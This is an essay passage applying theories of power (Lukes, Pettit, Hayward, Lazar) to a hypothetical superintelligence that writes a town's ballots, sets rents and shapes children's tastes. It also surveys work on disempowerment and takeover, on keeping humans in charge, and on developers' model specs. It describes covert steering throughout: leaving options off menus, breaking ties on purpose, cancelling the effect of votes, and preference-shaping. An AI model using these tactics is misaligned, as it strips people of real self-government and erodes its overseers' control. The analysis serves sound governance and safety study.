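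The conditions the superintelligence sets may matter more than its ballots. A vote about one riverbank hardly affects anyone's basic liberties, but rents, fares and schooling affect where people can live, travel and work. Pettit says that impersonal obstacles such as poverty can make people less able to choose and leave them open to domination by others, but he doesn't count every impersonal constraint as domination. Rents in most towns result from thousands of uncoordinated decisions, but in the riverside town one agent sets them and can change them at will, so they aren't an impersonal constraint there.

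A superintelligence that is unable to overrule people would therefore fail Pettit's test if it writes every menu and sets every condition, and nobody else can add to the menus or change the conditions. It can't veto a park or a boatyard, but it has little need for a veto because it can keep any plan it dislikes from reaching a vote.

### Upbringing

Suppose the residents gain the right to add any plan they like to the ballot and take control of rents and fares. The superintelligence, still unable to overrule them, keeps control only of the schools, where it raises children to love parks without telling them anything false. When they come to vote, every option is open to them and no one has the power to block any of them, so Pettit's list gives no clear reason to say that the superintelligence interferes with their choice.

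Some republicans count such cases as domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms dominate people partly because they can mould what people think for their creators' benefit, while users have no comparable power over the algorithms. On this view, the schools would count too. But a theory that treats uncontrolled influence on people's thinking as domination has to explain why a popular novelist doesn't dominate her readers. One possible answer is that readers can easily put the book down, while schoolchildren can't walk out of their lessons.

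Kolodny's *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025) offers the alternative of giving up domination as the main complaint. Kolodny calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two others, protection from invasion and objections to social hierarchy. He also accepts that some people may have power over others because they have more opportunity to influence the shared customs and ideas that shape everyone's lives. This describes the school programme better than Pettit's list does.

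However, Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can be one another's superiors or inferiors. The superintelligence isn't a natural person, so on his view the residents can't be its inferiors. Nor need any resident be inferior to another, since they have equal votes and equally little say in the schools. Even if the superintelligence were a natural person, its goodwill might be enough to remove the complaint. Pettit points out that, on Kolodny's account, a husband with legal power over his wife need not subordinate her if he is entirely well-meaning and regrets having that power.

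Pettit thinks any agent can dominate people, but he looks mainly at what happens to their options. Kolodny recognises power that works through shared customs and ideas, but his complaint about inferiority applies only between human beings. A superintelligence that shapes tastes through schooling doesn't fit either account well. To find out how much power it has over the residents' love of parks, a researcher would still have to ask, as Lukes does, what they would otherwise have wanted.

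## Can power be attributed to a machine that only sets conditions?

Lukes might reject the researcher's question about the superintelligence. In the preface published by Circus Bazaar, he attributes power to agents, either individuals or groups, and not to impersonal forces or to "machines or algorithms". On this view, the ballots, rents and lessons in the riverside town may have enormous effects, but it would be a mistake to say that the machine behind them has power over anyone.

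### Is an AI more like a ruler or a market?

Lukes takes most of his argument from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares large models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with print, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without hearing about it. A large model similarly condenses what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the model. People find it easier to think of such systems as characters, which is why Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

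Things without aims can still greatly affect who has power. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers and mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organise against what looked like a technical standard. The elevator owners had power over the farmers and used the grades to exercise it. It would be odd to say that the grades themselves had that power.

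If the superintelligence were like a grading scheme, Lukes would be right to look past it to the people who profit. Farrell and colleagues think that large models are like this because they only "sample and generate text and images", whereas an intelligent agent revises its picture of the world as evidence comes in and forms new goals. That is a poor description of current AI agents, which work towards a goal over many steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) makes a related point with an older example. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that it estimated a human had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. It had learned the move by playing against itself. AlphaGo isn't a language model, but it shows that an AI can do more than rearrange what people have already thought of.

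Lukes also overstates his source when he reports Farrell and colleagues as arguing that the very idea of creating autonomous, intelligent agents is misconceived. They argued only that it is misconceived to treat large models as agents. They wrote that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having an agent's abilities, since human brains have them.

The superintelligence in the riverside town is by definition an agent with aims, so it would meet the condition that Lukes himself set. The question of its power will never arise if nobody can build such a thing. Lukes's remaining doubt rests on his remark that "we are interested, in short, in the power of humans", which fairly describes what political theorists have studied so far.

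Lukes also leaves machines out because he thinks AI models lack independent moral judgment, the capacity to tell what is moral from what is merely customary. A superintelligence might lack it too, since skill at predicting, planning and persuading doesn't guarantee it. But this affects whether anyone can blame the superintelligence much more than whether it has power. A six-year-old king who can have a man arrested has power over that man, even though the king is too young to deserve much blame.

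Lazar likewise separates the agency that power requires from moral agency and from consciousness. On his test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. That is debatable while companies can retrain the chatbots. The superintelligence plainly meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only if its developers do not effectively control it.

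### Applying the dimensions to AI

In *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu distinguishes three levels of AI power. At the first level, AI takes over everyday decisions about people. At the second it affects the direction in which a society develops, and at the third it threatens humanity's existence. These levels match Lukes's dimensions only very roughly, because they differ in how much is at stake, while his dimensions differ in how power works. For example, an AI could reach Liu's third level by wiping out humanity without changing what anyone wants.

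Liu also argues that AI tends to make people feel inferior and to weaken their means of checking power. This argument is closer to Lukes's concerns. If residents expect their own plans for the riverbank to look foolish beside the superintelligence's, they may never make any.

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, propose a fourth face of power that acts on forecasts before people face a decision. A model in a hospital may mark some patients as high-risk before a doctor looks at the list, and one in an investigator's office may move some cases to the top of the queue. In the town, the superintelligence might foresee in January that residents will ask in May for a flood meadow, and lease the land to a sheep farmer in March.

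This looks more like the second dimension of power with better forecasts than like a fourth face. Bachrach and Baratz already counted decisions that suppress a challenge before anyone voices it as exercises of power. But human officials can seldom forestall a demand that people haven't thought of yet, so Tumin and Edelmann are right that forecasting could greatly extend this kind of power.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, begins by distinguishing power over people from power to get things done. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains the second kind without taking any power from her patients. So an AI's growing abilities don't by themselves show that people are losing power. But people may still lose it, because anyone who changes the world also changes the conditions in which others live. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that a person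 who plants trees or poisons forests decides what later generations will have to live with.

Bales adds that an AI may have reason to seek power over people only if its abilities fall within a certain range. A weak system can't get such power, while a very strong one may gain little from human labour and face little risk from human resistance. A superintelligence might therefore have no interest in controlling the residents, but it might want to build things that they would have to live among.

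Humanity could also lose its influence over the direction of civilisation, which Bales calls "disenfranchisement". He doesn't use the word for an AI that steers civilisation by shaping what people want, but he cites Lukes for such a case and says it raises similar issues. The riverside residents might keep all their votes and still be in this position.

### Conditions that nobody chose

Much of what limits people's lives comes from arrangements that nobody set up to limit them. Lukes and the political scientist Clarissa Hayward disagree about whether to call this power. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2008) presents their debate, using the example of housing in older American cities, where poor people and members of racially oppressed groups struggle to find decent homes.

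Some people can't find homes partly because of others who could have acted differently, such as a landlord who turns away Black tenants or an official who could fix a problem and doesn't. Lukes says that such people have power over those who can't find homes. But part of the problem comes from thousands of buyers, lenders and planners, none of whom could control the overall result, even by coordinating. Lukes calls this part structural and doesn't use the word "power" for it. He thinks that calling someone powerful partly means holding them responsible. In his book, he writes that if structures determined everything people did, there would be no place for power.

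Hayward replies that structural limits also come from people and that people can often change them. Researchers who look only for someone responsible will miss limits that are serious, unequal and possible to remedy. In *De-Facing Power*, which draws on research in an inner-city school and a wealthy suburban one, she describes power as a network of boundaries, such as laws, norms and identities, that limit what everyone can do, with effects that differ greatly between groups. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) judges power relations by how far the people affected can help to reshape them.

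This way of thinking draws partly on Foucault, who described how norms and identities can govern people without a ruler. Hayward and Lukes both think his followers have not explained why anyone should criticise one power relation and accept another.

The two also reject the idea that power consists only of conscious, intentional acts, and they accept political as well as moral responsibility. People are morally responsible when they deserve blame or praise, but they can be politically responsible for putting right an outcome that many of them contributed to without being at fault. In *Agency and structure* (2008), Keith Dowding argues that descriptions in terms of agents and of structures can both be true, and that a speaker's choice between them shows what the speaker wants to change. In *Re-structuring Power* (2010), Bates is less satisfied with both sides and thinks that each leaves some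 cases unexplained.

Hayward and Lukes would disagree much less about the riverside town. Hayward would count its rents, lessons and ballots as boundaries like any others, and Lukes would have an agent to hold responsible for them.

Lukes quotes C. Wright Mills, who used the word "fate" for events beyond the control of any group that is compact enough to identify, powerful enough to decide the matter, and able to foresee the consequences. A rise in rents is fate in this sense in most towns, but not in the riverside town, because the superintelligence there meets all three criteria. When people hand control of their conditions to a superintelligence, some of what used to be bad luck becomes something an agent does to them.

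### Losing influence with nobody in command

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could also take influence away from people without any single agent in charge. Companies replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. They use the money they make to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people, which makes them richer still. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care about its citizens. Eventually people have little say in the economy, the culture or the state, although no AI planned this.

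The town might instead have 10,000 ordinary AI systems and no superintelligence. One sets the rents in one building, another plans one bus route, and another picks one reader's headlines. Each does its narrow job well. After twenty years, the residents notice that nothing they vote for makes much difference.

Hayward could call this power and ask which boundaries to change. Lukes would look for people who could have made a difference by acting together, such as the councillors who licensed the systems or the companies that ran them. If he found nobody, he would have to say that no one had power over the residents, even though they would be just as helpless. Hayward's language seems more useful here because it keeps attention on what can be changed, even if nobody is to blame.

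*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who see their influence shrinking may well interrupt that progress. But if they don't, the result could be as bad as having a master, with the added difficulty that nobody could give the power back.

### What could it have found out?

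A superintelligence might claim that it too had affected people only by accident. Lukes tests such claims by asking whether the agent could have found out about the effects, which is how he separated the drug company from the early cigarette makers. He admits that applying this test requires a historical judgment about what people could discover at a given time.

Suppose a town clerk in the 1950s moves the polling station from the docks to a chapel on the hill. Fewer dockers turn out, and the boatyard loses the vote to the park. If nobody could then have known how much the distance would matter, the clerk is like the early cigarette makers, who could not have known that smoking was harmful. A clerk today who has turnout figures for every street, even if he never looks at them, is more like the drug company, which could have found out that its drug was dangerous. The superintelligence could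 nearly always have found out the effects of its choices, and often quickly.

The superintelligence can't plead ignorance of how moving a polling station would affect the result if it chose not to find out, just as a drug company can't plead ignorance if it chose not to run a trial. This holds even if the superintelligence's developers told it not to forecast votes when it plans polling stations. The excuse works only if the information really is out of reach, perhaps because the residents keep their travel and voting records to themselves and nothing else would reveal the same facts.

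Even a superintelligence couldn't foresee everything. Rain on polling day a year from now depends on details that nobody can measure, so if rain keeps people at home, the superintelligence has an excuse that Lukes would accept.

A more serious worry is that the test gives the superintelligence power over too much. Lukes counts inaction as an exercise of power when acting would have had a known result, as with US Steel's silence about smoke in Gary. If a resident slips on the quay in fog, the superintelligence could have foreseen that someone would fall there and put up a rail. In most towns, the few people who could have prevented an accident differ from one accident to the next, but here the superintelligence could have prevented every one.

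That isn't absurd, because it follows from controlling nearly all of a town's conditions. But it makes blame much harder to infer from power. The superintelligence had the power to prevent the fall. Whether it should have done so depends on what the residents asked it to do and on the burdens of prevention, including living in a town with a rail along every edge. In his dialogue with Hayward, Lukes helpfully suggests that people deal with tangled causes by telling a relevant story, which includes some links in the chain and leaves out others. Because a superintelligence could act on nearly every link, its ability to act doesn't help choose among them, and the choice depends entirely on what makes a story relevant.

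### Foreseen, but not intended

The superintelligence might also admit that it foresaw an effect but deny intending it. For example, it might choose a new bus timetable because that timetable is the cheapest. It knows that harbour workers will find it harder to vote and that the boatyard will lose as a result, but it would have chosen the same timetable if the workers had lived elsewhere.

Many moral philosophers think that side effects are easier to excuse than effects someone aims at, so the superintelligence may be less to blame if its influence is a side effect. On Lukes's view, this doesn't remove its power, because agents can have power whose effects they don't intend. Baldwin's reading of Dahl requires a purpose, so it gives less reason to attribute power to the superintelligence.

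Even on Baldwin's reading, the excuse depends on how far the stated purpose determines the choice. If every timetable that let the harbour workers vote cost 50 percent more, cost would explain the decision. But perhaps 200 timetables cost almost the same, and 120 of them lead to a win for the park and 80 to a win for the boatyard, so cost doesn't determine the result. If the superintelligence breaks the tie in the park's favour on purpose, it intends the effect. If it draws lots, it doesn't intend the effect, and the park has a 60 percent chance of winning.

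A very capable planner would probably find many ties like this, because it can think of so many ways to do a job. Researchers could use these ties to test whether the park's gains are side effects. If the park gained in every one of ten separate ties, the chance of this happening by lot would be about 0.6¹⁰, or 6 in 1,000, so the gains would probably not be side effects.

### Some menu had to be chosen

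Another defence is that the superintelligence had to affect the result because the town needed some ballot. This works only if every ballot it could have written would have led to the same result. Lukes requires that the agent could have acted differently, and the superintelligence could have written many other ballots. Similarly, a judge has to give a convicted thief some sentence, but she still has power over him because she chooses which one.

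Lazar draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. During the Covid-19 pandemic, online platforms had to decide which health information to show people first. People disagreed about what mattered, so no order was neutral. He concludes that the platforms could not avoid exercising power.

In the preface, Lukes notes that a nudge may be part of the existing arrangement of choices, so that nobody can trace it to a particular agent's deliberate manipulation. The superintelligence may have inherited a ballot paper from the 1920s that lists plans alphabetically, which gives the boatyard a slight advantage over housing and the park. At first, this advantage comes from custom. Once the superintelligence knows about it, leaving it in place is a choice, as leaving the layout alone was for Carolyn in her cafeteria. So a superintelligence that took over an old town could not treat the town's customs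 as nobody's doing for long.

### Whose power is it?

Perhaps the power belongs to the superintelligence's developers and whoever gave it its aims. In the preface, Lukes says almost nothing about AI's effects on power except that it gives people with the expertise to use it power over people who lack that expertise.

With many systems, the power clearly belongs to the people who make them rather than to the machine. Lazar describes how Apple and Google designed the protocol that let phones warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. They chose a decentralised version that health authorities couldn't use to support their own contact tracing, and so decided for whole countries how to weigh privacy against public health. Similarly, American courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict who will reoffend. If the head of the company that makes it prefers one definition of fairness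 to another, that preference can affect thousands of decisions.

Lazar thinks the answer changes when a system learns its own way of working and operates too fast and too widely for its designers to control. Tumin and Edelmann place power in the whole combination of data, machines, people and rules. They want researchers to ask who framed the system's objectives, who set its thresholds, who designed the means to override it, and who remains accountable. These are good questions to ask about a hospital, but in the riverside town the superintelligence might be the answer to some of them.

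As with the town's budget, researchers could vary one influence at a time, either the instruction or the system that carries it out. In a simulation of 100 of the town's ballots, changing the instruction from "keep the residents healthy" to "make the town rich" might change the winner in 70. Giving the original instruction to a different superintelligence might change the winner in 40. Whoever wrote the instruction would then have a great deal of power over the town, and the superintelligence would have substantial power of its own. The two figures don't have to add up to 100, because a single result can depend on both.

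Instructions are likely to leave a lot open because officials at every level have to choose between goals that have no common measure. Farrell and Shalizi make this point in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they argue against the idea that AI could turn a government into a machine for carrying out its leader's orders. During the Second World War, for example, the US War Production Board had to balance military needs against civilian ones. Similarly, an instruction to do what is best for the residents doesn't settle whether families should have a park or boat owners a boatyard, so whoever carries it out has to decide.

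If the developers could have found out that their system would shape a generation's tastes, then on Lukes's test they exercised power over that generation when they released it. They didn't need to foresee any particular ballot, just as a drug company can be responsible for harm without knowing which patients its medicine will harm. The developers remain responsible even if the superintelligence also has power, as a minister remains responsible for appointing a general who has power over soldiers.

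Whether the developers still have power depends on what they can do now. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't shape yours. Developers who can retrain the superintelligence at any time seem to have this kind of control over it, and through it over the town. But they would probably ask it for advice about the retraining, since it would know more about the subject. If it drafts the list of possible changes and explains the merits of each, the developers too are choosing from options it selected.

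## Can conditions be set in a way that leaves people in charge?

The residents of the riverside town may want a superintelligence to write their ballots and set their rents, because it would do both far better than they could. Several writers have tried to describe how it could help while leaving the decisions to people.

### Two ways to make someone a millionaire

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants a person to have at least $1,000,000. It foresees that she will earn $999,750 by her own efforts, so it gives her $250 and leaves. Another AI would give her $1,000,000 regardless of what she was going to earn, and she would end up with $1,999,750.

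If she had been inclined to do no work at all, the AI that tops her up with $250 would have foreseen this and given her the whole million. So the gift may not be the much smaller interference it looks like.

| | She works | She does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that tops her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI that gives $1,000,000 flat | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

Working adds nothing to her total under the top-up, whereas she keeps every dollar she earns on top of the flat gift. Yudkowsky concludes that the flat gift helps her more and steers her less.

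The same kind of help steers people more as the helper gets better at prediction. One objection is that the AI leaves after handing over the $250, so she would have only that much if she then stopped working. But a good enough forecaster would have foreseen her stopping and given her more. The objection is much stronger against a poor forecaster, whose mistakes leave her some influence over the result.

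The payment alone doesn't show how much the AI is steering her. An AI that gives everybody $250 makes the same payment as the one that tops her up. And an AI that gave her $1,000,000 because it wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750 would be steering her just as much. Yudkowsky accepts the awkward consequence that people may reasonably care how an AI reached its decision, even when its action is the same. A commenter on the post suggested that the important question is what the AI would have done if she had done more work or less. This is easier to test, because researchers could give copies of the AI different facts about her and compare the payments.

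A superintelligence could use top-ups to cancel the effect of a vote without overruling it. Suppose it wants the riverside town to have 40 hectares of green land, and a riverside park would supply 10. If the residents vote for the park, it creates another 30 hectares elsewhere. If they vote for the boatyard, it builds the boatyard exactly as described and creates 40 hectares elsewhere. The town gets 40 hectares either way, so residents who voted for the park to get more green land had no effect on the amount. If the superintelligence always created 30 hectares elsewhere, their vote would decide whether the town got 40 hectares or 30.

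### Rules like gravity

Yudkowsky proposes that the superintelligence stop adjusting its help to each case. Because gravity has no exceptions, people learn how it works and design their aeroplanes accordingly instead of praying to be spared. A superintelligence could give people a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough to plan around, and otherwise leave them alone. Yudkowsky takes the idea partly from legal precedent. Courts follow precedent partly because people can plan their lives better when they know how judges will rule, even if some rulings are imperfect.

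Such rules would end the top-ups. They would also make it harder to steer any one resident, because a superintelligence with 20 rules for everybody can't tailor them to 1,001 separate lives. But it could still choose rules that steer the town as a whole. The school programme described earlier changed each resident's chance of preferring the park by only a tenth, yet that made the result of the vote nearly certain.

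Choosing the rules is also a form of agenda control, even if it happens only once. The superintelligence might compare 500 possible sets of rules, forecast fifty years of votes under each, and pick the set under which parks usually win, after which it would have nothing more to do. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes better rules as only his own idea of what a good superintelligence would provide. He considers himself barred from programming that idea in directly, because he thinks the AI's values should come from what humanity would endorse on reflection. This takes the choice away from the programmers, but the superintelligence would still have to work out what humanity would endorse.

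No one can repeal gravity, but the residents need some way to change the rules if they turn out badly. The easier the rules are to change, the less anyone can rely on them when making plans.

Another commenter doubted that good rules could be simple. People want rules about concepts such as harm and fairness, which are easy to name but very hard to define exactly. Enforcing such rules reliably might require something like a mind, and people would then be living under an alien mind after all. Someone replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them fairly well because they reason in similar ways. By that standard, a rule against spoiling a neighbour's view is simple enough. The same person conceded that a mind smarter than humans is harder to predict. Residents could plan around such a rule only if the superintelligence applied it as a sensible neighbour would,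 even when it saw a better solution.

Human law already does poorly on this test, as Yudkowsky notes, since nobody can know all the regulations. One commenter proposes that the entire law should be short enough to read in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

Stable rules can also shape what people want. The school trips to parks each spring, for example, could follow a fixed rule that anybody can understand and that treats all children alike. Yudkowsky's proposal would not prevent this.

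### Offering options and standing back

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise AI developers for building systems as if the world would not react to them. They distinguish tools that widen people's options from tools that decide for them. They argue that systems which present options and defer to human judgment preserve the human role in deliberation that legitimate decisions require.

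Requiring a superintelligence to present options and defer to people's choices is not enough to leave them in charge. The one in the riverside town does both every time, and it would still meet that requirement after leaving the flood meadow off the ballot and raising children to love parks.

But Trivedi and colleagues also say that people need skills, information and attention to use their formal authority, and that a system can weaken all three. In their example, junior radiologists learn from scans an AI has already marked, while senior ones get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. The doctors then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from the confirmations. Trivedi and colleagues also share Carroll and colleagues' concern that satisfying people's wants can change those wants.

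These conditions make their position much more plausible. They want developers to test how a system affects people's skills and autonomy as part of its ordinary evaluation. In the town, researchers could ask a few residents each year to draw up a ballot without help. If the ballots got worse every year, the residents would be losing the ability to judge the superintelligence's work, even though it still deferred to them.

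### Questions instead of nudges

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) thinks people face a dilemma. Modern life involves so many complicated decisions that people who refuse AI's help may become ineffective, while people who accept it may find that their choices are no longer really theirs. He calls the second danger "autocomplete for life".

He argues that nudging becomes much more dangerous when AI does it. Everybody sees the same warning label on a soft drink, so people can argue about whether it should be there. If an AI shows each person something different, they have no shared experience to object to. A general notice that the system may contain nudges would be of little use, like a cookie banner. AI could also nudge people in almost any decision, including whether to keep using it.

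Koralus's deeper objection is that a central system presents choices through its own model of the world, so people have fewer chances to discover that the model is wrong. Market prices and scientific knowledge, by contrast, come from many people trying things and responding to the results. He illustrates the problem with default pension plans that invest in index funds. These may suit most savers today, but savers who never had to think about pensions will be poorly prepared to respond if the economy changes.

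This argument counts against even a well-chosen ballot in the riverside town. If the superintelligence leaves off every plan it expects to fail, such as the meadow, nobody learns whether those plans would have worked. The argument is weaker when the system's forecasts are nearly always right. But Koralus adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, and residents who only see plans they are sure to like would get little practice at that.

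He proposes an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the questions that matter and lets students reach their own conclusions. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning), in which a person would keep their judgment after considering an appropriate range of questions. Suppose someone in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant, and would make the same choice after careful thought. A delivery app then shows her a large banner about today's most popular dish, and she orders that for fear of missing out. She still has all the same options, but a little questioning would lead her to drop her new choice.

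Koralus admits that questions can manipulate people too, and that a sophist can look like a philosopher, so he requires the AI itself to seek the truth. An AI that meets this requirement still has a lot of room to influence the town's decision, because there may be a hundred fair questions about the riverbank and time for only five. Asking about midges and flooding will favour the park, while asking about quiet places and birds will favour the meadow.

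The other half of his proposal deals with this better. He wants people to own and control their AI systems, keep their conversations private, and choose among many competing systems. If the woman who wants the meadow can consult three questioners from different makers, none of them controls which questions she considers. But this requires more than one source of advice, which a town run by a single superintelligence doesn't have.

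Questions can also lead people to re-examine wants that their upbringing formed. A resident who has always loved parks might reconsider if someone asked why her school never visited a meadow. Or she might consider every question and still prefer parks, because her schooling also taught her what counts as a good answer.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) relies on the AI's character. He suggests that designers could make a superintelligence humble and cautious, so that it takes small steps, seeks approval first, and presents both sides of an argument. He would also include other superintelligences with different views in the discussion. He compares one version of this attitude to Daoism, with its preference for letting things be. A commenter, Jared Harris, worried that such an AI might slide into invisible manipulation, and quoted the saying that when the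 best leader's work is done, the people say they did it themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

### Measuring what people are able to do

A different approach is to make human power the AI's goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes measuring a person's power to get things done, as distinct from power over others, by how many different goals she could reach if she wanted to.

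To calculate it, the AI lists the person's possible goals and estimates the probability that she would achieve each one if she pursued it. It then squares the probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2:

W = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The result is in bits. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities gives less weight to outcomes she can't reliably bring about. Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above 1, but they used 2 in their experiment.

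That experiment used a small simulated world in which a locked door separated a person from most of the places she might want to go. The AI did not know where she was heading. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

The measure does not depend on what people actually want, so an AI that maximises it has no incentive to make them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues found that incentive in systems that maximise satisfaction.

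Suppose the woman who wants the meadow owns the riverbank and can choose among four plans. She has 2 bits of power. If the superintelligence blocked one of them, she would have log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so the measure registers the first dimension of power. It also registers the second, because leaving the meadow off her list has the same effect as blocking it. It even registers the loss of a plan she has never thought of.

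But someone has to decide which goals to count. If eight slightly different parks count as eight separate goals, they would give her 3 bits, more than a meadow, a park, a boatyard and housing would give her together.

The measure captures only part of the third dimension. If her upbringing made her choose parks out of habit half the time, whatever she wanted, her power would fall from 2 bits to about 0.8. If it made her want parks, she would still have 2 bits, because she could have any other plan if she wanted it. The AI might even have a reason to mislead her. Heitzig and Potham say it may give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helps those people achieve their goals, though they suggest adding a penalty to discourage it.

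A longer list of plans isn't always better, because people make mistakes when choosing. Suppose a person is 21 times as likely to pick the plan she wants as any particular other plan. With five plans, she picks the right one 84 percent of the time and has 1.8 bits of power. With 20 plans, she picks the right one only 52.5 percent of the time but has 2.5 bits, the most she can get. With 100 plans, the figures are 17.5 percent and 1.6 bits. An AI following the measure would offer her 20 plans, even though she would pick the wrong one almost half the time.

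The measure also handles voting badly. Suppose 1,001 residents choose between the park and the meadow, and the AI makes no assumption about what the others want. Any one resident's favourite wins with probability about 0.513, slightly more than half because her vote might break a tie. This gives her about −0.9 bits of power. If the superintelligence cancelled the vote and announced the park in advance, she would have exactly 0 bits, so on this decision alone, cancelling the vote scores higher. This happens because the measure squares probabilities to reward reliability. Without the squaring, the vote would score slightly higher. Heitzig and Potham ask for thorough independent testing before anyone relies on their approach, and collective decisions would be a good place to start.

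### What developers have promised

Companies already publish rules for how their AI should treat people's choices. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour the company wants from Claude. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar document, the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports a new principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop the AI.

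The table sorts the main commitments by the dimension of power they address.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First: prevailing in open conflict | Claude complies if Anthropic wants to pause it, and says so if it disagrees | Models cooperate with human monitoring, correction and shutdown |
| Second: controlling the options | Claude tells users what it can't help with, and doesn't pass off weaker help as its best | Models help people choose and act for themselves |
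| Third: shaping beliefs and wants | Claude doesn't lie, pursue hidden agendas or manipulate users against their interests, and avoids encouraging reliance that isn't in their interest | Models are truthful about what they know and do, and help people understand |

The commitments on the first dimension are the easiest to check, because an AI either stops or doesn't. The commitments on the second have a large exception. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, and Claude should usually go along if there is plausibly a legitimate reason. A town council could therefore tell it to discuss only three plans for the riverbank. Claude would still tell the woman that it couldn't help her with a meadow, which is a useful protection as long as she can find help elsewhere.

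On the third dimension, the rule against manipulating users "against their own interests" raises the problem that troubled Lukes, because somebody has to decide what those interests are. Anthropic's honesty rule is stricter, since Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, even for their own good. Anthropic also accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, but a person whose tastes the AI has shaped might endorse almost anything.

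OpenAI has held its position on steering since at least 2025, when it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Most of these rules are about how an AI treats the people it talks to. They would cover what the superintelligence tells a resident about meadows, but they give much less guidance on how it should set her rent or plan her children's schooling. Anthropic also has some broader rules. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. Whether this would protect the town depends on what "disempower" means, since the residents would keep all their votes.

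The documents also describe aims that today's systems don't always meet. Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story, says OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

Users have little control over the rules. OpenAI writes the Spec, developers build products within its limits, and users direct the AI within the limits set by both. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "help shape", but that gives people less power than a right to decide. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, a post on Doug Belshaw's blog, argues that Anthropic's document works well enough to make people complacent about who should write such rules. There is a case for leaving Anthropic free to revise the document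 for now. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, also by Mowshowitz, calls it at best a second draft and says it is too early to make it hard to amend.

### Who controls the menu-writer?

The residents would be more secure if they had rights of their own, such as the right to add a plan to the ballot. The woman could then propose her meadow, which would counter the second dimension of power. The superintelligence might still bury her plan among 300 of its own, so the town would have to limit how many plans the superintelligence could enter and draw the order of votes by lot. Even then, residents who had grown up loving parks might propose only more parks. The town could reserve a place on every ballot for a plan from outsiders, whose tastes the superintelligence hasn't shaped.

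Residents could also have a right to know why a menu looks as it does. The superintelligence could probably write a persuasive essay for any menu, so its working records would be more useful. They would show which plans it had considered, which it had dropped, and how it expected people to vote on each possible ballot. This would expose second-dimension power, and the school forecasts could reveal the third dimension. Residents would probably need an AI from another maker to help read the records. Even accurate records could be useless if residents' wants have been shaped. Suppose the records show that the superintelligence dropped the meadow because good towns have parks. Residents who learned the same thing at school may see nothing wrong with that.

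A right to change the rules could also cover rents, fallbacks and the school programme. It would therefore address the second dimension of power and, through the schools, part of the third. But it would give people little control if the superintelligence also wrote the ballot on the rules or decided what happened after a no vote. If rejecting the school programme meant having no school in September, parents would accept almost any programme.

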